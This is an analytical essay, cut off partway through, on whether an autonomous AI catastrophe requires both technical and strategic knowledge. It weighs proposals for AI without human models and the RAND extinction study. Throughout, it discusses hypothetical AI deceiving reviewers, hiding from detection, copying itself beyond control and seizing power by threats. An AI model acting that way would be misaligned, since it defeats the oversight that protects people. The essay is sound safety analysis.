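# Does an autonomous AI catastrophe require both strategic and technical knowledge?

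## The claim, its terms and its premises

The claim is that an autonomous AI catastrophe requires both technical and strategic knowledge. On this view, an AI system with deep knowledge of biology or engineering could not cause a catastrophe by itself if it knew almost nothing about people, institutions or its own situation.

Versions of this claim circulate in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it. They owe much to proposals for building advanced AI without models of human psychology, such as Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). If the claim is true, a developer could build a very powerful system to work on medicines, materials and cheaper energy, and make it safer by leaving out knowledge of people, for instance by training it on chemistry and physics but not on novels, news and social media. A developer who relied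 on the claim when it was false would be running a dangerous system while believing it was harmless.

Published versions tend to be more cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions narrowing an AI's knowledge to one domain as one of several ways to reduce the danger, alongside limiting what the system can do and how far ahead it can plan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a hypothetical system skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. Carlsmith thinks it "seems much less dangerous" and about as useful for curing cancer. Neither work concludes that such a system would be safe, and Carlsmith stipulates that his example, though it lacks certain skills, still has a good grasp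 of what power is for. Only the stronger "could not" claim would let a developer treat missing knowledge as a sufficient safeguard.

### Technical and strategic knowledge

Technical knowledge is knowledge of how physical, biological or computational things work and how to design them. Examples include how a protein folds, how much load a steel column bears before it buckles, and how an operating system shares memory among programs. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as a glassblower's sense of when the glass is ready. An AI system that learned from text may know a great deal of chemistry but have very little tacit knowledge.

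Strategic knowledge is knowledge of people, institutions and one's own situation that lets a planner foresee and shape how others respond. A planner might know which argument would win over a doubtful investor, or which official in a ministry can halt a project and what would prompt her to do it. An AI system might know that its present task is a test. A system's human model is the part of it that represents how people think, judge and behave. Its situational awareness is its knowledge of what it is, whether it is being trained, tested or used, and what its outputs can affect. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) includes in situational awareness such facts as which company trained the model and who has administrative access to it.

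Researchers disagree about how much situational awareness current models have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found emerging support for strategic deception but highly contested evidence for situational awareness. These findings are compatible because recognising a test is only a small part of situational awareness.

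Shevlane and colleagues also list nine dangerous capabilities, which can be sorted by these definitions. Contributing to new weapons and building new AI systems draw mainly on technical knowledge. Deception, persuasion, political strategy and situational awareness are strategic. Long-horizon planning is neither, since a chess program plans too. Self-proliferation, the ability to get out of one's computers and run copies elsewhere, mixes the two. They describe it as exploiting a flaw in the software or inducing an engineer to break the rules, and then earning money to rent computing power. Cyber-offence also mixes the two, since their description includes evading the people who watch for intruders.

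Some subjects resist sorting altogether. Epidemiology is one. In the simplest textbook treatment, the average number of people whom one case infects, in a population without immunity, is

R₀ = c × p × d

where c is the number of contacts a person has per day, p the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and d the number of days for which a case stays infectious. The last two are mostly biology. The contact rate is a fact about people: how they work, travel and greet each other. Yet as a fixed number from past surveys it does not help a planner predict how anyone would react to a plan, and it can count as technical. A richer model might predict how many people would stay at home after a health warning, or how a government would respond to rising case numbers. A planner could use that model to choose the announcement that produces the reaction it wants, so it is strategic. The line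 runs through the middle of the discipline.

Building codes raise a different difficulty, because knowledge of the same text can be technical or strategic. A code may set a minimum staircase width for a given number of occupants. An engineer who treats that rule as a design constraint, like gravity, is using technical knowledge, even though a committee wrote it with frightened crowds in mind. Strategic knowledge includes which clauses inspectors check, when a city grants exemptions and how to word an application so that it passes. Kumar and Garrabrant met a similar problem in their example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, a task that is hard even to specify without modelling the people who will use the system.

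In doubtful cases, the test is whether the knowledge would let a planner predict how people will respond to its moves and choose those moves accordingly. The answer will often be a matter of degree, as Carlsmith concedes about his related term, strategic awareness. He applies that term to planners whose models represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people. His rough test is whether the system could answer, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. Strategic knowledge is broader, since a system that has learned which compliments make people agree has some of it even if its plans don't involve power.

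### What counts as an autonomous catastrophe

An autonomous catastrophe is harm to a large part of humanity that an AI system causes through its behaviour or outputs and that no human intended. This is far above the scale that many writers on AI risk call extreme. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, set their threshold at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Carlsmith is concerned with something broader, the permanent disempowerment of more or less everyone. An autonomous catastrophe need not involve disempowerment, because a plague that no one controls would also qualify.

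An autonomous catastrophe is also different from loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and notes that even scenarios in which people cannot regain control will not always end in extinction or catastrophe. An autonomous catastrophe could also happen without any loss of control over the AI. For example, a system in a sealed room could answer one question with a design, and its operators could switch it off the same evening. If they then built the design and it killed a billion people, that would still be an autonomous catastrophe.

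Such a case shows why the words "behaviour or outputs" matter, and why human involvement does not rule a case out. People may build the thing, pay for it and use it in good faith. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes similar dangers on a smaller scale. An agent that designs nuclear reactors might overlook the risk of a radiation leak, and an agent that plans the synthesis of a compound might fail to assess its toxicity. Nobody in these examples wants the harm, and the agent need not be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A case still fits the definition if the users are reckless, but not if a user wants mass death, however much the AI helped.

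### Two imagined systems

Two imagined systems make the claim testable. The technical-only system has high technical knowledge and almost no strategic knowledge. It could design an enzyme or a turbine, but it does not know that regulators exist, what would make one suspicious, or that it is a program on a company's servers. The closest early precedent is the machine in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. Its designers keep it from modelling minds, apart from a short list of permitted models, but it remains extremely good with matter and technology. The strategic-only system is the reverse. It reads people well, understands how organisations make decisions and knows its own position, but it could not design a molecule, write a working program or explain why a bridge stands up.

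Both systems differ from existing ones and from any that developers are likely to build, but they are useful for isolating one variable. To isolate it, the technical-only system should not be harmless for some other reason. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI's knowledge from its affordances, the range of actions open to it, and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. A technical-only system with no affordances would be safe because it could not act, whatever it knew about people. So the system should have some channel to the world, at least answers that people read and may act on. It may also be misaligned, and it may plan. A system can plan without strategic knowledge. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo, which plans its moves but models only the Go board.

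### The argument for the claim

A system's route to harm is the chain of steps from what it knows to damage in the world. The argument is that every route long enough to reach catastrophe includes steps that a system with only technical knowledge cannot complete.

1. An autonomous catastrophe needs effects on a vast scale.
2. Getting from technical knowledge to effects on that scale takes steps that depend on people, on institutions or on the system's own situation.
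3. A system without strategic knowledge cannot take those steps.
4. Nobody and nothing else takes them for it.
5. It cannot acquire the strategic knowledge that it lacks.

Therefore a technical-only system cannot cause an autonomous catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Write C for the catastrophe, E for the vast effects and S for the steps in premise 2. Premises 1 and 2 give C → E → S. If the steps occur, either the system takes them or something else does. Premises 3 and 5 rule out the system, now and later, and premise 4 rules out everything else. So S does not occur, and neither does E or C.

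Carlsmith's own argument has six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each a probability, so any doubt about a premise lowers his estimate of that catastrophe (about 5% in 2021, revised to more than 10% in 2022). The premises here are meant to show that a catastrophe is ruled out, so doubting one weakens the case for safety. If, for illustration, premises 2 to 5 each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the probability that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one were false, the system's ignorance would no longer rule out a catastrophe, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow.

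Premise 1 follows from the definition, but it sets a threshold of harm that small accidents do not reach. Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

The argument depends most on premise 2. The premise is appealing because a design on a screen hurts no one until somebody pays for it, builds it, gets it licensed, and keeps it running after the first warnings. Carlsmith gives a reason to think the last step is the hard one. Systems that do not seek power may do much harm, but they will not resist when people try to stop them, so he finds it difficult to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time. The obvious difficulty for this reasoning is a self-propagating agent, meaning a pathogen, program or machine that makes further copies of itself after release. Carlsmith mentions pathogens and computer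 viruses in a footnote as a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, but sets them aside because they lack agency and intelligence. That addresses whether they would seek power, but not how many people they could kill.

There are other reasons to doubt premise 2. Bengio and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help a system escape human control from capabilities that increase the damage it can then do, such as designing bioweapons. This distinction would support the premise if escaping control took strategic knowledge and doing damage took technical knowledge, but they list cyber attacks alongside deception among the capabilities that help a system escape. If a technical skill can replace a strategic one there, a system would need considerably less to cause a catastrophe. *the basic reasons i expect agi ruin*, a forum post, goes further and argues that almost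 any plan that would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal would kill everyone if carried out. If that is right, knowledge of people is irrelevant, although the claim is only about plans that are carried out and leaves open who carries them out.

Premise 3 looks secure when the steps are things like deceiving an inspector. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets its claims beside Carlsmith's and lists situational awareness as a precondition where he lists strategic awareness. But that is a precondition for seeking power, and a system may do harm without seeking power. It may also get past an obstacle without understanding it. For example, a program that sends out ten thousand differently worded requests will probably get some of them granted without knowing why.

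Whether premise 4 is true depends more on the system's surroundings than on the system itself. A successful drug passes through thousands of human decisions on its way to patients, and the software that proposed the molecule doesn't need to understand any of them, because people at the company do. The same would be true of a dangerous product that everyone mistook for a useful one. Shevlane and colleagues point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model with detailed knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which becomes significantly riskier once it can interact with a second model that plans. The example concerns deliberate attacks, but the division of labour does not depend on anyone's bad intentions.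 Developers already connect models in this way with scaffolds, software that links AI models to each other, to tools and to memory so that they can carry out long tasks.

Premise 5 concerns what a domain-restricted system, one whose makers deliberately limit its knowledge to certain subjects, could find out for itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on how to build a documented argument that a system is safe, calls a claim "knowledge-limited" if it states that the model can neither access nor infer information beyond its authorised domain. A developer can cut off access to a database and check that the connection is gone, but inference is harder to exclude. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even highly abstract tasks such as puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. That is far less than a working model of humans, and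 how close a capable system could get to one from such information is an open question.

### The mirror claim

The mirror claim is that a strategic-only system cannot cause an autonomous catastrophe either. The argument for it keeps premise 1 and swaps the two kinds of knowledge in the others. The other premises become that turning influence over people into effects on a vast scale takes steps that depend on how physical, biological or computational things work, that a system without technical knowledge cannot take those steps, that nobody else takes them for it, and that it cannot learn how.

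The argument keeps its form when the two kinds of knowledge are swapped, but its premises are not equally plausible. Technical help is already widely available. Armies have weapons and people who maintain them, and power grids have engineers, so a system that could only persuade could contribute to a war without knowing how a missile works. The premise that nobody else takes the missing steps is therefore harder to believe for this system than for the technical-only one, where someone else would have to supply judgement about people for a machine that does not know it needs any.

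Let C stand for an autonomous AI catastrophe, and let T and S stand for technical and strategic knowledge in the system. The claim that a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge, C → (T and S), is equivalent to two claims together, C → T and C → S. The five premises support C → S, and neither claim follows from the other. Whether "requires" means a law without exceptions or a strong tendency is a separate question. The claim also doesn't imply that both kinds of knowledge are enough for a catastrophe, since a system with every kind of knowledge might have good goals or no means of acting.

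The two halves also have different implications for developers. If only C → S is true, keeping psychology and politics out of a chemistry system helps make it safe, but keeping chemistry out of a persuasive chatbot doesn't guarantee that it is safe. If only C → T is true, the chatbot without chemistry is the safe one, and the chemistry system may be dangerous even if it has little knowledge of people.

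## What "requires both" can mean

The claim that an autonomous catastrophe requires both technical and strategic knowledge has at least three readings, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Under strict necessity, every route to harm needs both kinds of knowledge, and a surplus of one never makes up for a shortage of the other. On the trade-off reading, more of one kind makes up for less of the other, so strong technical knowledge can overcome the handicap of weak strategic knowledge. On the route-by-route reading, some routes need both kinds and others need only one.

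Suppose a burglar wants to get into a guarded warehouse. If the door opens only to someone who has coaxed a password out of the guard and then repaired a jammed mechanism, both skills are strictly necessary, because no skill at repairs will reveal the password. If the burglar only has to lure the guard away for long enough to pick a lock, the two skills trade off. The faster he can pick the lock, the less convincing his excuse has to be, and vice versa. If the warehouse also has a back door with a lock but no guard, and a side door with a guard but no lock, whether he needs both skills depends on which door he uses.

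Whether a developer can prevent a catastrophe by leaving knowledge of people out of a chemistry system depends on which meaning is correct. If both kinds of knowledge are strictly necessary, the omission works however good at chemistry the system becomes. If there is a trade-off, so that more skill in chemistry can make up for less knowledge of people, the omission may work for this year's system and fail for a better one. If the answer varies by route, the omission closes some routes and leaves the rest as dangerous as before, so the developer needs to know which routes it closes.

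### A formula for the first two readings

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs such as labour and machinery combine into output. One standard function covers both strict necessity and the trade-off reading by changing a single number:

H = (aT^r + (1 − a)S^r)^(1/r)

H is a system's capacity to cause a catastrophe, T is its technical knowledge and S is its strategic knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight a, also between 0 and 1, sets how much T counts relative to S, and they count equally when a = 0.5. The exponent r sets how easily one kind of knowledge can substitute for the other. When r is a very large negative number, H is close to the smaller of T and S. As r rises, a high level of one makes up for more of a shortage of the other, and when r is a very large positive number, H is close to the larger of the two.

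A system close to the technical-only one might have T = 0.9, S = 0.1 and a = 0.5. At r = 1 the formula is a plain average, (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1) = √0.09 = 0.3. The last column below shows what happens when the developer removes the remaining strategic knowledge.

| Value of r | What H becomes | H at T = 0.9, S = 0.1 | H at T = 0.9, S = 0 |
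|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | the minimum | 0.1 | 0 |
| towards 0 | the geometric mean | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | the average | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| towards +∞ | the maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These numbers only illustrate the readings. Nobody has a scale on which a system's knowledge of biology is 0.9, and no value of r here comes from an experiment.

The dispute is over how the two kinds of knowledge combine, and the same system scores anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on the answer. The last column also shows that a system with no strategic knowledge has no capacity for catastrophe unless r is above 0, in which case technical knowledge alone gives it some.

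Whether a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge depends on how high H must be. Suppose H must be at least 0.6 and the system has perfect technical knowledge, T = 1. With the minimum, the system needs S of at least 0.6. With the geometric mean it needs 0.36, since √0.36 = 0.6, with the average it needs 0.2, and with the maximum it needs none. So a system may need some of both kinds of knowledge even if they substitute for each other fairly freely. If H only had to reach 0.5, a system with perfect technical knowledge would need no strategic knowledge under the average.

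The route-by-route reading needs one such formula for each route, and the system's overall capacity is the highest H among them. Suppose that seizing power depends on the minimum of T and S, while a purely technical accident depends on 0.7 × T. At T = 0.9 and S = 0.1, H is 0.1 for the first route and 0.63 for the second. Removing all strategic knowledge reduces the first to 0 but leaves the second at 0.63. Adding more routes that need both kinds of knowledge would not change this, so finding that most routes need both would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

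The formula treats a and r as constants, but they depend on the world around the system. Carlsmith argues that, other things being equal, an AI system would find automated factories, laboratories and power grids much easier to control than ones that depend on human labour. As the economy automates, a planner needs to win over fewer people, and technical skill counts for more. The ability needed to succeed also changes, because Carlsmith says the success of a misaligned bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. He expects future defences to be considerably better than those of 2021, partly because AI will help to run them.

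### What published lists require

Several researchers have listed what an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe. They define catastrophe differently, and their lists support different readings of "requires both".

Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is the strategic awareness described earlier, a grasp of what gaining or keeping power would lead to.

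Only the last of these is strategic knowledge by definition. Planning is neither strategic nor technical knowledge, and a system can have advanced capability by being extraordinarily persuasive without knowing any engineering. His list therefore supports the claim that catastrophe requires strategic knowledge, but not the claim that it requires technical knowledge, which is only one of several kinds of advanced capability. His examples of dangerous specialists fit this. A system skilled at hacking could copy itself widely, one skilled in science could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could swing an election. He stipulates that all of them plan and are strategically aware.

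Carlsmith also does not offer the list as a complete account of what makes a system dangerous. He says he leans towards conditions that are necessary for risk rather than sufficient, and that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both. His argument also covers only one risk, the disempowerment of humanity by systems that seek power, and he grants that there are many other reasons to worry about AI. If a system with no concept of power designed something that killed a billion people, that would be a counterexample to the claim that every autonomous catastrophe requires strategic knowledge, but not to his argument.

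*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, gives the clearest statement of strict necessity. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, through nuclear war, engineered pathogens, or deliberately heating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

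The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but they could not rule it out for pathogens. They judged geoengineering a true extinction threat but acknowledged that AI's part in it was unclear, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article that quotes the study at length. From the three scenarios they drew up four requirements. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, the ability to connect to the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection. Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

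The requirement for an objective falls outside the division between technical and strategic knowledge, because an objective is not knowledge. Controlling physical systems and running without maintainers depend mainly on technical knowledge and on access. Persuasion and concealment are strategic. If Vermeer is right, an AI needs both kinds of knowledge to cause extinction, and technical skill cannot make up for an inability to deceive.

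According to The Sociable, the RAND team lists different requirements for each scenario. For pathogens, they are the objective, a robust way of acting on the physical world and the ability to survive without maintainers. Acting on the physical world would take either human assistance or generally capable robots. An AI with enough such robots might have little need to persuade anyone, though it might still have to hide. For geoengineering, the requirements are the objective, the ability to orchestrate large-scale chemical manufacturing and the ability to hide what is going on. Survival without maintainers is not on this list, perhaps because gases that persist for hundreds or thousands of years keep doing damage after the AI has stopped. Neither list contains all four requirements, so the separate scenarios fit the route-by-route reading better than the summary does.

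Three scenarios also cannot show that persuasion is strictly necessary, because that would require ruling out every route without it, including those nobody has thought of. The study does give good reasons to think that extinction is difficult by the methods it examined.

Shevlane and colleagues take a looser view in their 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities, written when researchers were only starting to test models for such things. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities but didn't say which combinations matter most. They also pointed out that other people or systems can sometimes fill a model's gaps by doing the missing part themselves. This is a different kind of substitution from the one in the formula, where more technical knowledge makes up for less strategic knowledge inside a single system.

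Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. For the technical-only system, the result depends heavily on which assumption is used. If we assume misuse, the system may well count as highly dangerous, because a malicious user can supply the knowledge of people that it lacks. If we assume only misalignment, the result depends on whether the system could do without that knowledge or get it from people who mean no harm. A single safety rating based on this rule could therefore be right about misuse but give very little information about an autonomous catastrophe. They also left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, which is one way a system with no bad goals might kill people.

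### Extinction, lost control and mass death

The answer also depends on what "catastrophe" means. Three common meanings are human extinction, permanent loss of control over AI, and millions of deaths. Each requires a system to know different things, so they can't simply be ranked from hardest to easiest.

Extinction is the hardest outcome to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as Vermeer points out in Scientific American, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak. An AI trying to cause extinction would have to find the survivors and keep acting after society had collapsed, which is why the RAND team says it would need to have extinction as its goal and be able to run without human help.

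Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out accidental disasters on a smaller scale. If an AI system's designs caused a plague that killed 99.99% of people, that would be an autonomous catastrophe even if nobody had intended it and the system could not have hunted down the survivors. The RAND study also counts a nuclear war as falling short of extinction, since some people would survive, although Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that AI cannot cause a catastrophe is treating "catastrophe" as if it meant extinction.

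Critics of the study have replied that it leaves out the more likely order of events, in which humans lose control first and extinction follows later, if at all. People who take power by force seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace, for example by ordering some people to kill others or to make weapons on a false pretext. The critics also saw no reason for a far more intelligent system to limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of.

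Rotterdam supports only part of this reply. It shows that a conqueror can win control without killing most of a population, but not that an AI system without an army could do it. The German army had invaded four days before the bombing, and its commanders threatened to bomb other cities next. The Dutch gave in to an organised power that could carry out its threats.

An AI that controlled people could have them maintain its computers, so it would not need to run without human help until much later, and it would need to hide only until it had taken control. That makes two of the RAND team's requirements easier to meet. But an AI that rules by threats has to know which threats people will believe, who can order a surrender, and when a population will keep fighting anyway. If extinction comes through control, strategic knowledge matters more than in the RAND scenarios, and technical knowledge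 may matter less.

The strategic half of the claim is strongest if "catastrophe" means permanent loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A system that knows only chemistry is not general-purpose, so it cannot cause loss of control in this sense. This follows from the definition alone, and such a system might still harm people in other ways.

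A less restrictive definition may allow an exception. Carlsmith compares two attempts to correct an AI's behaviour. A laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. If a system has already copied itself to an unknown number of machines in many countries, getting rid of it could be much harder. He is writing about systems that seek power, but the difficulty of finding all the copies comes from their number and location, and would remain even if the program was unaware of the search. Most people would still hesitate to say that a program had taken control of anything just because it was hard to remove.

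The claim that both kinds of knowledge are strictly necessary is least plausible if "catastrophe" means millions of deaths. An AI system would not have to reach every isolated village or stay in power afterwards. It would not even have to aim to kill anyone, since a flaw in something that hundreds of millions of people use could be enough. With a pathogen or program that spreads after release, an even smaller initial mistake could be enough. Ten million deaths would be a little over 0.1% of humanity, which falls short of the threshold for an autonomous catastrophe. But a route that can kill ten million by accident might kill a billion if people responded more slowly, so the lower figure is still useful for testing what technical knowledge can do without strategic knowledge.

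### When the missing knowledge sits outside the system

All three readings so far assume that the AI system must have the knowledge. One objection to Carlsmith's conditions is that, when people and AI act together, the planning and strategic awareness may come from the people, the AI or both. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had no goals and no understanding of politics. The people who built and released it planned for years and gathered the intelligence, and the worm contributed only its technical capability.

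The objection adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Here the AI is superb at optimising but cannot plan strategically and knows nothing of its situation. A person who wants power breaks his plans into steps the AI can carry out, makes the critical judgements himself, protects the operation from scrutiny, and then expands it. Everyone else, except perhaps a few collaborators, ends up permanently disempowered. If AI systems become this capable before they can plan strategically and understand their situation, the danger arrives sooner than Carlsmith's conditions suggest.

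An obvious response is that this only relocates agency. The person and the AI together plan, know their situation and have advanced capability, so the pair meets the three conditions and Carlsmith's account survives. Defenders of the objection answer that the location matters in practice, for three reasons. Preventing misuse takes different measures from preventing an AI system from developing its own agency, and institutions such as police forces already have experience with misuse. A person directing an AI leaves traces, such as messages and money transfers, that an AI reasoning internally does not. And autonomous systems aren't limited by how many systems one person can direct at once.

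These are good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but they don't refute the response, because the pair does meet all three conditions. "Requires both" is ambiguous, since the claim can be about the AI system or about everyone and everything involved. The second version is almost trivially true, because any group that includes ordinary people has plenty of strategic knowledge. It would also be useless to a developer, who can leave psychology out of a model's training data but can't remove customers' knowledge of it. Only the first version could justify leaving psychology out, and it depends on the people around the system not supplying the missing knowledge.

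The altered paperclip story is not an example of an autonomous catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' worries into two broad paths, humans weaponising extremely powerful AI and humans losing control of it. The story belongs on the first path because the power-seeker intends to disempower everyone else, and an autonomous catastrophe is by definition one that no human intended. His success would show that a technical-only system can be a dangerous weapon, but it would not settle whether such a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

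A small change makes the story fit the definition again. Suppose the person wants only to sell a cheap new material that the AI has designed, and believes it is harmless. He raises the money, wins over the regulators and builds factories on four continents, and years later the material turns out to be poisoning the people who live with it. Nobody intended the harm, and he supplied all the strategic knowledge, so the AI needed none.

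Two of the three practical differences then look less reassuring. There is no crime for the police to stop, and the messages and payments that might expose a conspirator are the ordinary records of a company that believes in its product. The limit on how many systems one person can direct still applies, but it offers little protection if thousands of companies each direct one.

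## What the absence of human models does for safety

Premise 3 is that a system without strategic knowledge cannot take the steps towards catastrophe that depend on people, institutions or its own situation. The best case for this premise comes from researchers who proposed building powerful AI without human models, because they had to explain what such a system could not do.

### Proposals for AI that does not model people

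Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, describes the behaviorist genie on Arbital. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. Yudkowsky compares the behaviorist kind to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described behaviour without theorising about what goes on in people's heads. It might be allowed to model commuters as a flow of bodies through a station, for example, but not as individuals with beliefs and suspicions.

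Yudkowsky's reason for the restriction is that several dangers seem to depend on detailed models of minds. An AI that understands its programmers can deceive or manipulate them. An AI that simulates a person in enough detail might create something conscious that can suffer (mindcrime). An AI that understands AI minds may find it easier to improve itself. This one restriction could reduce all of these dangers and still leave the genie good enough with matter and technology for game-changing achievements.

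Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build the genie. It could watch its own reasoning, notice when a problem is about to require a model of a mind, and switch to one of the permitted models. It would have to reliably recognise every such problem, including problems about things that people only partly affect, such as, perhaps, the price of steel or the water level in a reservoir. Alternatively, the genie could run on an algorithm that its makers fully understand, never improve itself, and wait for a human to approve each new subject. He worries about the workload, since the genie might ask to model some new aspect of people once per second.

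*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a simpler method called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect the model's internal workings with transparency tools to make sure that it never processes information about anything outside these subjects. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, suggests that solving purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could be worth more than any other use of advanced AI. A system trained this way would be close to the technical-only system, and he expects it to be much less able to trick people than a system with complex models of human behaviour.

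### Why a good-looking design is better evidence

The main argument of Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* is about checking an AI's work. In its example, a team has built a very capable AI and wants it to design a mass transit system for a new city. The team is fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe. The team first tests the AI on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. Each time, the AI produces a sensible-looking design, with metrics and arguments in its favour. The team has to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

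Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the AI has a human model. The team wants a good design, but can only check whether a design looks good to people with limited time and information. An AI that knows only about transit can produce a convincing design mainly by producing a good one. An AI that also knows what impresses reviewers could aim to impress them instead, which may be easier. For instance, an optimistic forecast of passenger numbers takes less work to produce than a timetable that still works when a train breaks down.

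Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(good | approved) = P(approved | good) × P(good) / P(approved)

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good designs. This figure and the others in the table are invented to show how the chance that an approved design is good depends on the designer.

| Designer | Designs that are good | Bad designs that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved design is good |
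|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Human model, selects designs for approval | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| The same, where bad designs are easier to produce | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| No human model, but the design is too complex to review properly | 50% | 80% | 53% |

In the first row, the review raises the team's confidence from 50% to 90%. In the second, it leaves their confidence unchanged, because bad designs pass as often as good ones. The reviewers are the same people with the same skills in both rows, but in the second the designer's choices depend on their judgement, so the review is no longer an independent audit.

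Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam. Her mark shows how well she knows the subject if she studied it, but if she studied past papers, it shows how good she is at passing exams, and the higher it goes, the less it shows about her knowledge. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone aims for it.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models does not solve the whole problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers will adjust the AI and try again, so the process still favours designs that get past reviewers. In the first row of the table, a bad design has a 10% chance of approval. If the engineers try ten versions without fixing the underlying fault, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the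 pressure from an AI that models its reviewers, because it acts less often. An AI with an accurate model of the reviewers could run through ten flawed designs internally, pick the one that would pass, and show them only that one. The argument also suggests that a team using a technical-only system should count the versions it rejects, because each rejection makes the next approval weaker evidence that the design is sound.

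The audit argument is also limited when reviewers cannot understand a design well enough to find its faults, as in the last row of the table. Their approval is then weak evidence that the design is safe, even though nothing in it aims to fool them. This is likely to be common when the AI is much better at engineering than its reviewers. Leaving out human models removes faults that the AI selected because people would miss them, but people can still miss other faults.

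The argument also applies mainly where human judgement is the only test. Reviewers of a transit design can measure travel times and reliability in a simulation, and a designer cannot improve those figures by knowing what reviewers like. Human models weaken an audit most when the goal is hard to measure, such as making a city pleasant to live in. But such goals are also the hardest to give to an AI that does not model people, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that nobody has a clear way to specify what we want in complex domains without human models. The method therefore offers the least protection on tasks where a persuasive wrong answer is the greatest risk.

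### Bugs and manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also base an argument on ordinary programming mistakes, which researchers could make even if they knew exactly how to build a safe AI. An AI's behaviour depends on the information it has, so a mistake in a system with a lot of information about human preferences is more likely to produce behaviour that depends on those preferences. If a system meant to do a limited task ended up pursuing some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something connected to what people want. An AI whose objective was human preferences with the sign reversed would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

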